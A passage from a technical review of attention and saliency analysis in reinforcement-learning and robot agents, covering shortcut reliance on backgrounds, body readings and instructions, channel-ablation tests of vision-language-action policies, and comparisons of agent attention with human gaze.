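Whether an agent memorises the background also depends on the design of its network, and more capacity does not always make memorisation more likely. In another test, Song and colleagues gave agents only the part of the input that changes between levels, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each level. NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA failed even with 2.

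Similar problems can affect the reward itself when a network has learned to predict it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the saliency maps of such a network for Breakout usually highlighted the ball most, although the score display also changes with every point. The paper still recommends removing the display when testing reward-learning methods on Atari games. Its saliency maps predicted which changes to a game would affect the learned reward, but not whether an agent trained on that reward would still learn the right behaviour in the changed game.

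### Looking for cues that nobody listed

A standard attention profile could miss the clouds in Sonic because few researchers would put them on a list of objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which does not require such a list. It computes relevance maps for many inputs and groups similar ones, so researchers can inspect a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps.

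The researchers tried SpRAy on an image classifier that was good at recognising horses and found four groups of relevance maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". They also used SpRAy to discover that a second classifier recognised aeroplanes by the padding around the edges of pictures, which they had missed when inspecting the maps by hand.

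Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the method to Video Pinball and Breakout. In games, it is best at finding cues that matter only in some situations, such as the pinball icons. A timer that receives relevance in every frame would not form its own group, but it would be visible in the examples from every group. Researchers could use these groups to list the objects before they compute a profile, including any unexpected region.

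## Profiles over sensory channels such as vision and body position

The Atari agents described so far receive only images. A robot or a simulated body usually receives several kinds of input, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. An attention profile can then have one entry per channel, or modality.

### From muscle commands back to the senses

Beylier and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated human arm with five joints and 26 muscles. The arm belongs to User-in-the-Box, a framework for simulating how people use devices. Its network processes the two channels separately before combining them:

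1. Three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer turn the image into a list of features.
2. A single fully connected layer of 128 units does the same for the non-visual inputs.
3. The network joins the two lists end to end and passes them through two shared layers of 256 units.
4. The actor outputs 26 numbers between −1 and 1, one per muscle, and the critic outputs a value estimate.

The LRP pass splits relevance between the two lists where they join, then carries each share back through the corresponding encoder to its inputs. The entry for vision is the total relevance of all pixels, and the entry for proprioception is the total relevance of all body readings.

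Because body readings can be negative, the arm profiles use the LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1. This rule can assign negative relevance, so a channel's entry can be small because positive and negative relevance cancel within it. For example, if some pixels have a total relevance of +5 and the rest −4, the entry for vision is 1.

Explaining a muscle command also requires a reference value, because an output of 0.4 can only be explained relative to another output. Beylier and colleagues use zero, which leaves the muscle's activation unchanged. Positive outputs increase it and negative ones decrease it. LRP distributes the output itself, which is its difference from zero, so the relevance describes why the muscle tightened rather than staying the same. With a reference of 0.3, only 0.1 of the 0.4 would be left to explain, and the split between the channels might differ.

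Relevance can also cancel between commands to opposing muscles, because the published formula adds signed values. Suppose one muscle has an output of +0.5, with 0.4 from vision and 0.1 from proprioception, and its opponent has an output of −0.5, with −0.3 from vision and −0.2 from proprioception. Vision then sums to 0.1 and proprioception to −0.1, so the total is zero and the percentages are undefined. Separate totals for positive and negative relevance would show how much cancels.

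### Comparing thousands of pixels with a few joint angles

The channels differ greatly in size. *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (Selder, Beylier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework, with frames of 120 by 80 pixels, or 9,600 numbers. The angle, velocity and acceleration of five joints are only 15 numbers.

LRP splits relevance between the channels where their two feature lists join, and each encoder conserves the relevance it receives, so the number of pixels does not directly favour vision. A channel can still receive more relevance if its list is longer or its activations are larger. If the visual list had 256 features and the other 128, with similar weights and activations, vision would receive about two thirds of the relevance before any training. The untrained network's profile is therefore a useful baseline, and a change from it is more informative than the share itself.

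Gradients have no such conserved total, and they depend on the units of measurement. Expressing an angle in degrees instead of radians makes its gradient 57 times smaller, even if the network behaves identically. Summing absolute gradients over 9,600 pixels also gives vision far more terms than proprioception. Comparing channels by their gradients is close to arbitrary unless the researcher corrects for both effects, although comparing the same channel in two similar agents still makes sense.

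Units of measurement also affect LRP within the proprioceptive channel. LRP applies the squared-weight rule to the first layer of the network, which is the only layer in the non-visual encoder. Suppose an acceleration of 100 has a weight of 0.01 and a velocity of 1 has a weight of 1. Both contribute 1 to the next neuron, but the rule gives the velocity 10,000 times as much relevance.

This matters for one of the finer profiles that Beylier and colleagues computed. In both of their arm tasks, attention to accelerations fell during training and attention to velocities rose, which they link to the need to control the speed of movement. The shift shows that the weights changed, but the relative sizes of the profile's entries may partly reflect the numerical range of each input.

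In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to avoid the problem of units. This method multiplies an input's difference from a reference value by the average gradient between the two, so a change of units cancels out. They trained a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning and calculated the percentage of the total attribution that came from each of nine types of body reading, which together contained 64 numbers. Four types made up around 80% of the total: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity.

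They then trained new policies on only these four types. These policies performed about as well as those trained on all nine, but leaving out a key type sharply reduced performance or the rate of successful learning. This is good evidence that the percentages can guide the choice of sensors. It is weaker evidence about what the original policies relied on, because a new policy can learn to do without a reading that an old one depends on.

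### Parking a car and pressing buttons

In the first arm task, the agent has ten seconds to park a remote-controlled car in a marked area using a joystick. Early in training, reward came mainly from moving the arm towards the joystick, and attention to proprioception rose. Later, reward depended on parking the car, and attention shifted to vision, which ended with the larger share.

The joystick stays in one place, so an agent can learn to reach it without seeing it, whereas parking requires seeing the car. But attention to vision may also have risen late because the vision encoder has four layers to train and the body-position encoder has one. To separate these explanations, a researcher could start every episode with the hand already on the joystick. Attention to vision should then rise much earlier if reward drives the shift, but still rise late if the vision encoder is slow to learn.

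In the second task, a display shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching one of four buttons. Vision and proprioception both received attention early on. Vision's share grew as the agents began to press the correct buttons, but proprioception's remained larger. It is unclear how many agents these curves represent, since the text gives three per task and the figure caption gives ten.

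The agent needs vision even though vision has a small share, because without seeing the display it would have to guess among four buttons. But it needs to read the colour only once per trial, while joint angles matter throughout the movement.

### Did the agents overfit to body position?

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorized the button positions. The buttons never moved, so an agent that had read the display could press the right one without looking at the buttons. They trained a second group on a version of the task that randomly shifted the buttons by 10 cm, and compared the groups after 50 million steps.

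The agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons than those trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, d = −1.31, ten agents per group). Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, and the minus sign means the fixed-button group had the lower average.

The study describes the test as a paired t-test, which is designed for matched measurements, such as the same agent before and after a change. These two groups trained separately, so an unpaired test suits the design better. The published numbers suggest that the researchers did in fact run an unpaired test:

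| Test | t | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.31 × √5 = 2.93 | 18 | about 0.009 |
| Paired | 1.31 × √10 = 4.14 | 9 | about 0.0025 |

"Paired" is therefore probably a slip in the description, and it does not undermine the result.

A more serious problem is that the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, with a spread of 12.0, compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents. Their greater attention to the buttons could come from incomplete training. Comparing these agents with early checkpoints of fixed-button agents that scored equally badly would help rule this out.

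A replication with another saliency method was inconclusive. Beylier and colleagues repeated only this comparison, and only with gradients, because the arm agents take several days to train. The moving-button group again had the higher average, but they report only "p > 0.01", which could be 0.02 or 0.5.

The study reports no test of the fixed-button agents with the button moved. Overfitting means that an agent fails when conditions change, so the claim that these agents overfit remains a plausible hypothesis. In such a test, an agent that relies on memory should press where the button used to be.

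In a simulator, the researcher could also keep the correct movement the same and draw the buttons 10 cm away from the places that respond to touch. An agent that relies on memory would still score, while one that aims at what it sees would miss.

### Black targets on a black background

Selder and colleagues did test trained agents under changed conditions, in other tasks with the same kind of simulated arm. They used PPO to train 247 simulated users to point at a target or follow a moving one. Each user trained with its own combination of grey levels for the background, the target and arm, and any distracting object. They then changed the grey levels and measured performance again, but did not compute saliency maps.

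The agents trained on black objects against a black background performed best in both tasks when there was no distractor, but they were the least robust. In the pointing task, even minor changes in brightness made their success collapse. Agents generally coped better with changes that preserved the order of brightness, for instance when the objects remained darker than the background.

A stationary distractor had the same shape as the target, so the agents could tell them apart only by brightness and performed worse when the contrast between them was low. When the distractor moved, its brightness had little effect on performance.

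Selder and colleagues conjecture that the black-on-black agents are fragile because they treat every pixel above zero as part of an object and every zero as background. Since the pointing target appeared in random places, shading presumably left some of its pixels slightly above zero. A researcher could test this idea by adding 0.02 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This leaves no zeros but preserves the contrast, so only agents that use the shortcut should fail. The 247 agents are public, so the test would take little effort.

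Most configurations have only one trained agent, and each pointing result comes from 20 trials. With that many trials, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the exact ranking of the best agents is uncertain. The collapses are too large to be explained by sampling error. A channel-level profile might not have revealed the problem, because vision could have the same share in a robust agent and a fragile one.

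### Replacing one channel of a robot policy

Robotics researchers have run more direct tests, replacing one channel and counting how often the robot still succeeds. Most of the policies they tested learned by imitation, reproducing actions from recorded demonstrations without receiving any reward, so the results may not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, which choose movements from camera images and a written instruction, often together with body readings. *DeRail* (2026) tested five policies fine-tuned on demonstrations, including two that also model how the scene will develop. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and ran 2,000 episodes for each policy and replacement. A uniform image replaced the camera views, "remain still" replaced the instruction, or the body readings stayed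 frozen at their first values. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the original task:

| Policy | Normal input | Frozen body readings | "Remain still" | Uniform image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 41.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.9 | 19.3 | 1.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 86.6 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | – | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | – | 58.7 | 0.1 |

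The figures for normal input come from earlier publications. Two of the five policies take no separate body-position readings, and none could work without images. The few successes without images were largely accidents, in which the arm repeated one movement and happened to turn a stove knob.

OpenVLA-OFT lost all its success without images, 38% with the wrong instruction and 57% with frozen body readings, which adds up to 195%. Losses can total more than 100% if a task needs several channels at once, or all be close to zero if each channel can stand in for another. The shares of an attention profile always add up to 100%, so they cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

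The kind of replacement also matters. Frozen body readings stop matching the camera images as soon as the arm moves, so π0's collapse may come from false rather than missing information. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared missing and outdated images in two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, each trained with and without proprioception.

When the wrist camera was black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with proprioception and GR00T in 8.0%. Neither succeeded in any episode without it. When the wrist image froze instead, success was close to zero with or without proprioception. Proprioception also helped the policies hold on to objects. If the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with proprioception and 28.7% without.

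When the scene camera was blacked out on a real robot, the version of π0.5 with proprioception succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the version without it succeeded in none. When the wrist camera was blacked out, both versions failed every trial. Proprioception can partly replace the camera's view of the robot, but it contains no information about where the object is.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) comes closer to an attention profile. Its method replaces a channel's input, measures the effect on the robot's trajectory and expresses the effects as shares. The order of the channels was similar but not identical across four kinds of replacement, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.82. The shares also changed within an episode. In one suite, the wrist camera contributed prominently at the start, and proprioception became more important later.

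### When a policy ignores its instruction

The high success rates with "remain still" fit earlier reports that robot policies ignore language. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy carried out its usual task when given a meaningless string of letters. It also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed, which suggests that it had memorised part of the movement.

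A blank instruction is unlike anything in training, so Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave three imitation-trained policies the instruction for a different task. They calculated the share of success that depends on the instruction:

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

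For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 2% on the Object suite and 100% on the Goal suite. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object suite, the scene is enough to identify the task. The policy therefore follows the instruction only when the scene doesn't identify the task.

OpenVLA-OFT has a separately trained version for each suite, but this does not explain the pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports on a single version trained on all four suites. With unreadable instructions, that version succeeded in 10% of Goal episodes, 82% to 86% of Spatial episodes and 100% of Object episodes.

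But redundancy does not always lead a policy to ignore a channel. Li and colleagues found that the original OpenVLA needed the instruction for at least 97% of its success in every suite. OpenVLA has the same underlying model and training data as OpenVLA-OFT, but it lacks the wrist camera and body readings and produces its actions differently. Any of these differences could explain why it relied on the instruction.

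### Body position as a shortcut

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, provide the clearest case of a policy that depends too much on body position. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all recorded at a table height of 80 cm. The table shows successes out of 30 at three heights:

| Table height | With body readings | Body readings corrected for height | Trained without body readings | Same, with wide-angle wrist cameras |
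|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 30 | 17 | 29 |

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Zhao and colleagues shifted only the body readings to compensate for the new table height. The policy then succeeded every time. Since it could otherwise do the task at all three heights, its failures must have come from how it used those readings.

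Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, offer an explanation based on how such policies learn. Their networks join the outputs of separate encoders end to end, like the simulated arm's network, and learn by imitation. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels in the image change, but the reading of how far the gripper is open changes clearly. Training reduces the error fastest through the body readings, which leaves less of an error signal to train the visual encoder.

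Policies with vision alone did better on all eight simulated tasks, averaging 73% success against 63% for policies with both channels. To locate the weakness, Lu and colleagues had a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the combined policy for ten steps at a time. The switch did little harm during steady movements but reduced success when the robot had to find its next target, such as the base.

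They then slowed the training of the proprioceptive encoder around such moments. The resulting policies outperformed the vision-only ones on all eight tasks, so body readings were useful once they no longer held back visual learning. The same imbalance might help explain why proprioception dominated in the button task, but nobody has tested this in the simulated arm.

Removing body readings can also make a policy worse. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without them succeeded in 18.2% of episodes on LIBERO's Object suite and 2.0% on its Long suite. When the full policy took over from failed attempts just before or at the grasp, it completed 94.4% and 91.7% of them. The policy without body readings recovered in only 5.6% of the same situations.

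Camera choice may account for part of this disagreement. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026) reports that policies with a narrow camera view did much worse without proprioception, while policies with a fisheye camera hardly needed it. A wide view shows where the robot is relative to its surroundings, which makes much of the proprioceptive information redundant. Zhao and colleagues similarly needed wide-angle cameras to get good results at 90 cm.

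Direct evidence from robots trained by reinforcement learning is scarcer. In *A comparison of visual representations for real-world reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers cut a vacuum gripper's body readings from 27 numbers to two. With two, it succeeded in every test on unseen objects or situations and did better than with all 27. In *VE2VF* (2026), by contrast, a vision-only policy matched one with vision and body readings under training conditions, but its performance dropped more when the researchers disturbed the task.

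Both studies compared separately trained policies, so they measured how useful a channel is for learning, not how much a particular trained agent relies on it. The correction that Zhao and colleagues applied to π0 would also measure that reliance in the button-pressing agents. A researcher could shift a trained agent's joint readings slightly, leave the image unchanged, and check whether its finger misses the button by the corresponding distance.

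## Using human gaze as a reference

An attention profile might show that 30% of an agent's attention falls on the oxygen bar in Seaquest, but judging whether that is too much requires a separate standard. One possible standard is the gaze of skilled players, who tend to look at whatever matters for their next move.

### From eye tracking to a gaze map

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in six Atari games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They trained 540 PPO agents that differed only in game, random seed and discount factor.

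The gaze data came from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of people playing 20 Atari games with an eye tracker tracking their eyes. The games advanced almost frame by frame because players' eye movements are rushed and inaccurate at the normal 60 frames per second.

Recorded gaze covers only the screens the experts saw, and agents get into situations that experts avoid. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network for each game to predict where an expert would look. On held-out recordings, the correlation between predicted and real gaze averaged 0.562, ranging from 0.447 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.666 in Ms. Pac-Man.

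The agents' saliency maps were computed with the blur method and compared with predicted human gaze on 100 screens per game, taken from a trained agent's play.

### Two measures of similarity

If P is the agent's map and Q is the human map, each scaled to add up to 1, the two measures are:

CC(P, Q) = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P · σ_Q)

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Qᵢ · log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

CC is the ordinary correlation between the human and agent maps across pixels. It penalises an agent equally for attending to something people ignore and for ignoring something people look at. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical maps and grows as they become less alike. It weights each pixel by human attention, so it mainly penalises an agent for ignoring what people look at. Guo and colleagues wanted a measure with this emphasis because people can attend to things without looking at them.

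The measures can disagree, as in this invented example with four regions instead of pixels:

| Map | Ball | Paddle | Score display | Bricks | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Agent A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Agent B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.59 | 1.27 |

Agent B is more human-like by correlation, but agent A is more human-like by KL because B almost ignores the paddle. KL still penalises A a little, since the 40% of its attention on the score display leaves less for the ball and paddle.

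### Similarity and score

The average correlation between the agents' saliency maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Within each game, Guo and colleagues also correlated this similarity with the agent's score across ten checkpoints. This second correlation averaged 0.813, excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored. It fell to 0.404 when they replaced the gaze map with a map of on-screen motion, and to −0.258 when they used a map of eye-catching colours, edges and brightness.

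These controls show that some plausible maps track the score less well than gaze does. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. The result was also less consistent when Guo and colleagues used human players' screens and recorded fixations instead. In Frostbite, the correlation with score was then −0.46 by one measure and 0.34 by another, neither statistically significant.

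Comparing different algorithms avoids the problem of a shared upward trend. Across 24 trained models per game, including DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.631, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. For this comparison, the researchers cropped out the score display, which tends to draw the attention of algorithms that learn action values. Cropping makes the comparison fairer but removes a known difference between agents and people.

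Even after training, the agents' saliency maps correlated with human gaze maps at only 0.320, which means that the two share about 10% of their variation. Maps from agents that differed only in random seed correlated at 0.924, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the low correlation with human gaze.

Some of the similarity may reflect the layout of the screen. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find the regions needed to predict a player's next action. They scored how well these regions matched predicted gaze, with 1 as the chance level. Regions derived from human play scored 3.75 and those from agents' play scored 3.25, but a blob in the middle of the screen scored 2.92. Guo and colleagues did not include a central blob or similar control for comparison.

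### How the discount factor shifts attention

Guo and colleagues trained agents with seven values of the discount factor γ, from 0.1 to 0.9999, and found that attention, averaged over the games, was most human-like at 0.9. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value, compared with 61% at 0.99 and 99.5% at 0.9999.

With higher values of the discount factor γ, agents also attended to objects that matter only in the long run. In Breakout, agents with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those with γ = 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left. In Seaquest, agents with γ = 0.9 focused on an approaching enemy, and those with higher values also attended to the oxygen bar.

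The default discount factor (γ) of 0.99 gave the best scores in most games, but agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter horizon helps an agent focus on urgent targets. The experiment cannot confirm this, because changing the discount factor changes the learning problem itself. Returns over a short horizon also vary less, which can make learning easier regardless of what the agent attends to.

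The average also hides differences between games. Similarity peaked at a discount factor of 0.5 in Seaquest and 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge, so no single value makes agents most human-like in every game.

### Diagnosing a lost life

An agent can lose a life because it missed the danger or because it responded badly. Guo and colleagues used gaze to separate these causes:

1. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. They left out Freeway, where the agents played almost perfectly.
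2. They measured the similarity between the agent's saliency and predicted gaze in these frames.
3. They compared the result with the similarity in the 100 ordinary frames.

If similarity is lower before a loss, they infer "bad perception", meaning the agent tends to overlook what matters. If it is higher, they infer "bad policy", meaning the agent attends to the right things but chooses the wrong action.

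Similarity between the agents' attention and the gaze model's output fell in Montezuma's Revenge and rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Montezuma's Revenge example, the agent attended to the bottom of a ladder while the gaze model marked the player's character and a nearby enemy. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to its own character and the ghost about to catch it, as a person would, but still ran into the ghost. Breakout had one example of misplaced attention, in which the agent ignored the ball, and one of failure despite attending to the right object, in which the agent missed a ball it could still have reached.

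They also tested the agents on late-game screens that only the human experts had reached. Similarity to human attention fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear, such as a polar bear in Frostbite. In Breakout, the correlation fell but KL barely changed. The agents apparently still attended to the ball but, unlike people, also attended to the unfamiliar pattern of bricks.

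### Where the diagnosis can go wrong

Besides containing the agent's mistake, the frames before a loss usually show an enemy close to the player's character, so a person looks there. An agent that always attends to its own character will then seem more human-like than it does in ordinary frames, even though its attention hasn't changed. It would be better to compare the frames before a loss with equally dangerous frames that the agent survived.

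The last frame before a loss may also be too late to show the original error. In one Seaquest example, both the agent and the gaze model attended to an empty oxygen bar, so the failure counts as a bad decision. But the agent needed to surface much earlier, and if it ignored the bar until it was empty, the original error was one of perception. Repeating the comparison at several points before the loss would help to show when the error began.

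An agent can also attend to an object but misidentify it. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are dangerous at some times and edible at others. An agent that mistakes a dangerous ghost for an edible one could still have a saliency map that matches human gaze.

The gaze model was least accurate on Montezuma's Revenge, which further weakens the diagnosis for that game. The model learned from experts, who seldom face the situations in which these agents die, so low similarity may partly reflect errors in predicted gaze. The agents also never scored a point, so they had learned little about perception or decisions.

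Memory complicates the comparison in every game. A person can glance at the oxygen bar, remember roughly how full it is and look elsewhere for several seconds. A standard Atari agent receives only the last four frames, so it has to read the bar from the current input at every decision. A good agent without memory may therefore need to attend to the bar constantly, even though this differs from human gaze.

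People also look ahead of moving objects. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to catch a rolling ball from demonstrations with recorded gaze. The robot succeeded in 52% of trials with a marker drawn on the camera image at the predicted gaze position, 12% with the marker on the ball, and 14% with no marker. This suggests that the human operators looked where the ball was going. An Atari agent, however, cannot get a ball's current position from the empty spot where the ball will land, so its saliency should be on the ball.

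Krauss and Yairi tested more directly whether gaze covers everything an agent needs. They trained improved DQN agents on six games with part of the encoded image masked out. The masks based on human actions and on gaze let through about 16% of it on average, and a reversed version of the action-based mask let through the other 84%. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full image scores 1, the results were:

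| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Regions that predict human actions | 1.10 |
| Everything except those regions | 0.68 |
| Regions people look at | 0.52 |

The difference between 1.10 and 1 is not statistically significant. The low score for gaze is informative because the mask included about three seconds of recent gaze, not just the current position. In the driving game Enduro, for example, people watch the distant road and rarely look at their own car, but its position affects how they should steer. The comparison is not quite even because the gaze mask was all-or-nothing, while the action-based mask allowed intermediate weights.

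Low similarity to human gaze is not by itself evidence of a mistake, and high similarity does not show that an agent has perceived the situation correctly. *CR-Eyes* (2026) describes an agent that must choose where to look on an Atari screen. The agent located the character it controlled but still did not play effectively.

Interventions could distinguish bad perception from bad policy. To test for bad perception, a researcher could make the overlooked enemy brighter and check whether the agent avoids it. To test for bad policy, the researcher could freeze the convolutional layers and retrain only the layers above them. If the agent then learns to escape the enemy, the convolutional layers already carried the necessary information.

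### Training agents on gaze

If human-like attention helps, training an agent towards it should improve its play. Most of the recent experiments do this by adding a penalty for differing from human gaze. The penalty applies to activity inside the network or to the weights of its attention layers, not to a saliency map.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used such a penalty in 15 Atari games, with agents that learned by imitating people rather than from reward. In one version of each game, the training images displayed the player's previous action, which gave the network a shortcut for predicting the next one. Gaze training raised scores by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the games with the shortcut.

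The larger gain fits the idea that gaze steers an agent away from misleading cues, since players have no reason to look at the displayed action. But the protection was incomplete, because in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained agent with the shortcut still scored lower than an ordinary imitation agent without the shortcut.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They recorded the gaze of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and trained a network to predict it. These predictions guided the driving agents for only the first 500 training steps. The table shows how often the agents completed their task without a collision:

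| Task | Guidance | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | None | 35% | 18% |
| Following a car | Human gaze | 64% | 62% |
| Turning left | None | 71% | 33% |
| Turning left | Human gaze | 71% | 65% |

In the left-turn task, both groups were equally successful in training, but the guided agents did much better in the new town. Attention maps suggested that unguided agents timed their turns by the sidewalk instead of the oncoming cars. The averages are uncertain because each comes from five agents whose results varied widely.

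The benefit may not depend on human gaze in particular. In four further scenarios where other vehicles hid pedestrians or cars, gaze-guided agents succeeded in 75% of trials on average and unguided agents in 56%. Agents guided by class activation maps, which a network can produce without human data, succeeded in 72%. Agents given random guidance succeeded in 51%, so what the guidance highlights does matter.

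Zhuang and colleagues repeated the test of whether human-like attention goes with higher reward. They found a significant relationship in the left-turn task (R² = 0.377) but not in car following (R² = 0.128, p = 0.19). Both analyses included the agents trained to match human attention, so they cannot show that the same relationship would arise without this guidance.

Robot policies that learn by imitation have also benefited from gaze guidance, provided that it is weak. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used gaze predicted by an existing model. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8% with a weak gaze penalty but fell to 41.6% with a very strong one.

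Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, then recorded real gaze while people controlled a robot. Across 18 tasks, success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. On six of the tasks, they compared several targets for the robot's attention:

| Target | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Whole image equally | 49.5% |

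The benefit of recorded gaze therefore came from more than a general tendency to concentrate on one area. However, gaze training did not clearly make the robot less sensitive to changes in the scene. When Pani and colleagues moved objects or added distractors, success fell by 15.5 percentage points without gaze training and 16.5 points with it. The gaze-trained robot did better under both conditions because its success rate was higher to begin with.

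Zhou and colleagues tested Pani and Yang's penalty with recorded gaze on six other robot tasks. Average success rose from 26.3% to 33.3%, but success fell on two of them, including from 42% to 20% on towel folding. Drawing a marker at the predicted gaze position gave a much higher average of 56.0%. Part of that gain depends on the marker being present during use. In a bowl-stacking task, removing it from a trained robot's input lowered success from 72% to 58%.

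The usefulness of gaze data also depends on how people demonstrate the task. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared gaze recorded while people used different demonstration devices. Natural gaze produced the best policies, especially in unfamiliar conditions, whereas gaze recorded with some devices occasionally made a policy perform worse than one trained without gaze. One suggested reason is that people operating a robot remotely watch its gripper to control it, although the robot already gets the gripper's position from its own sensors.
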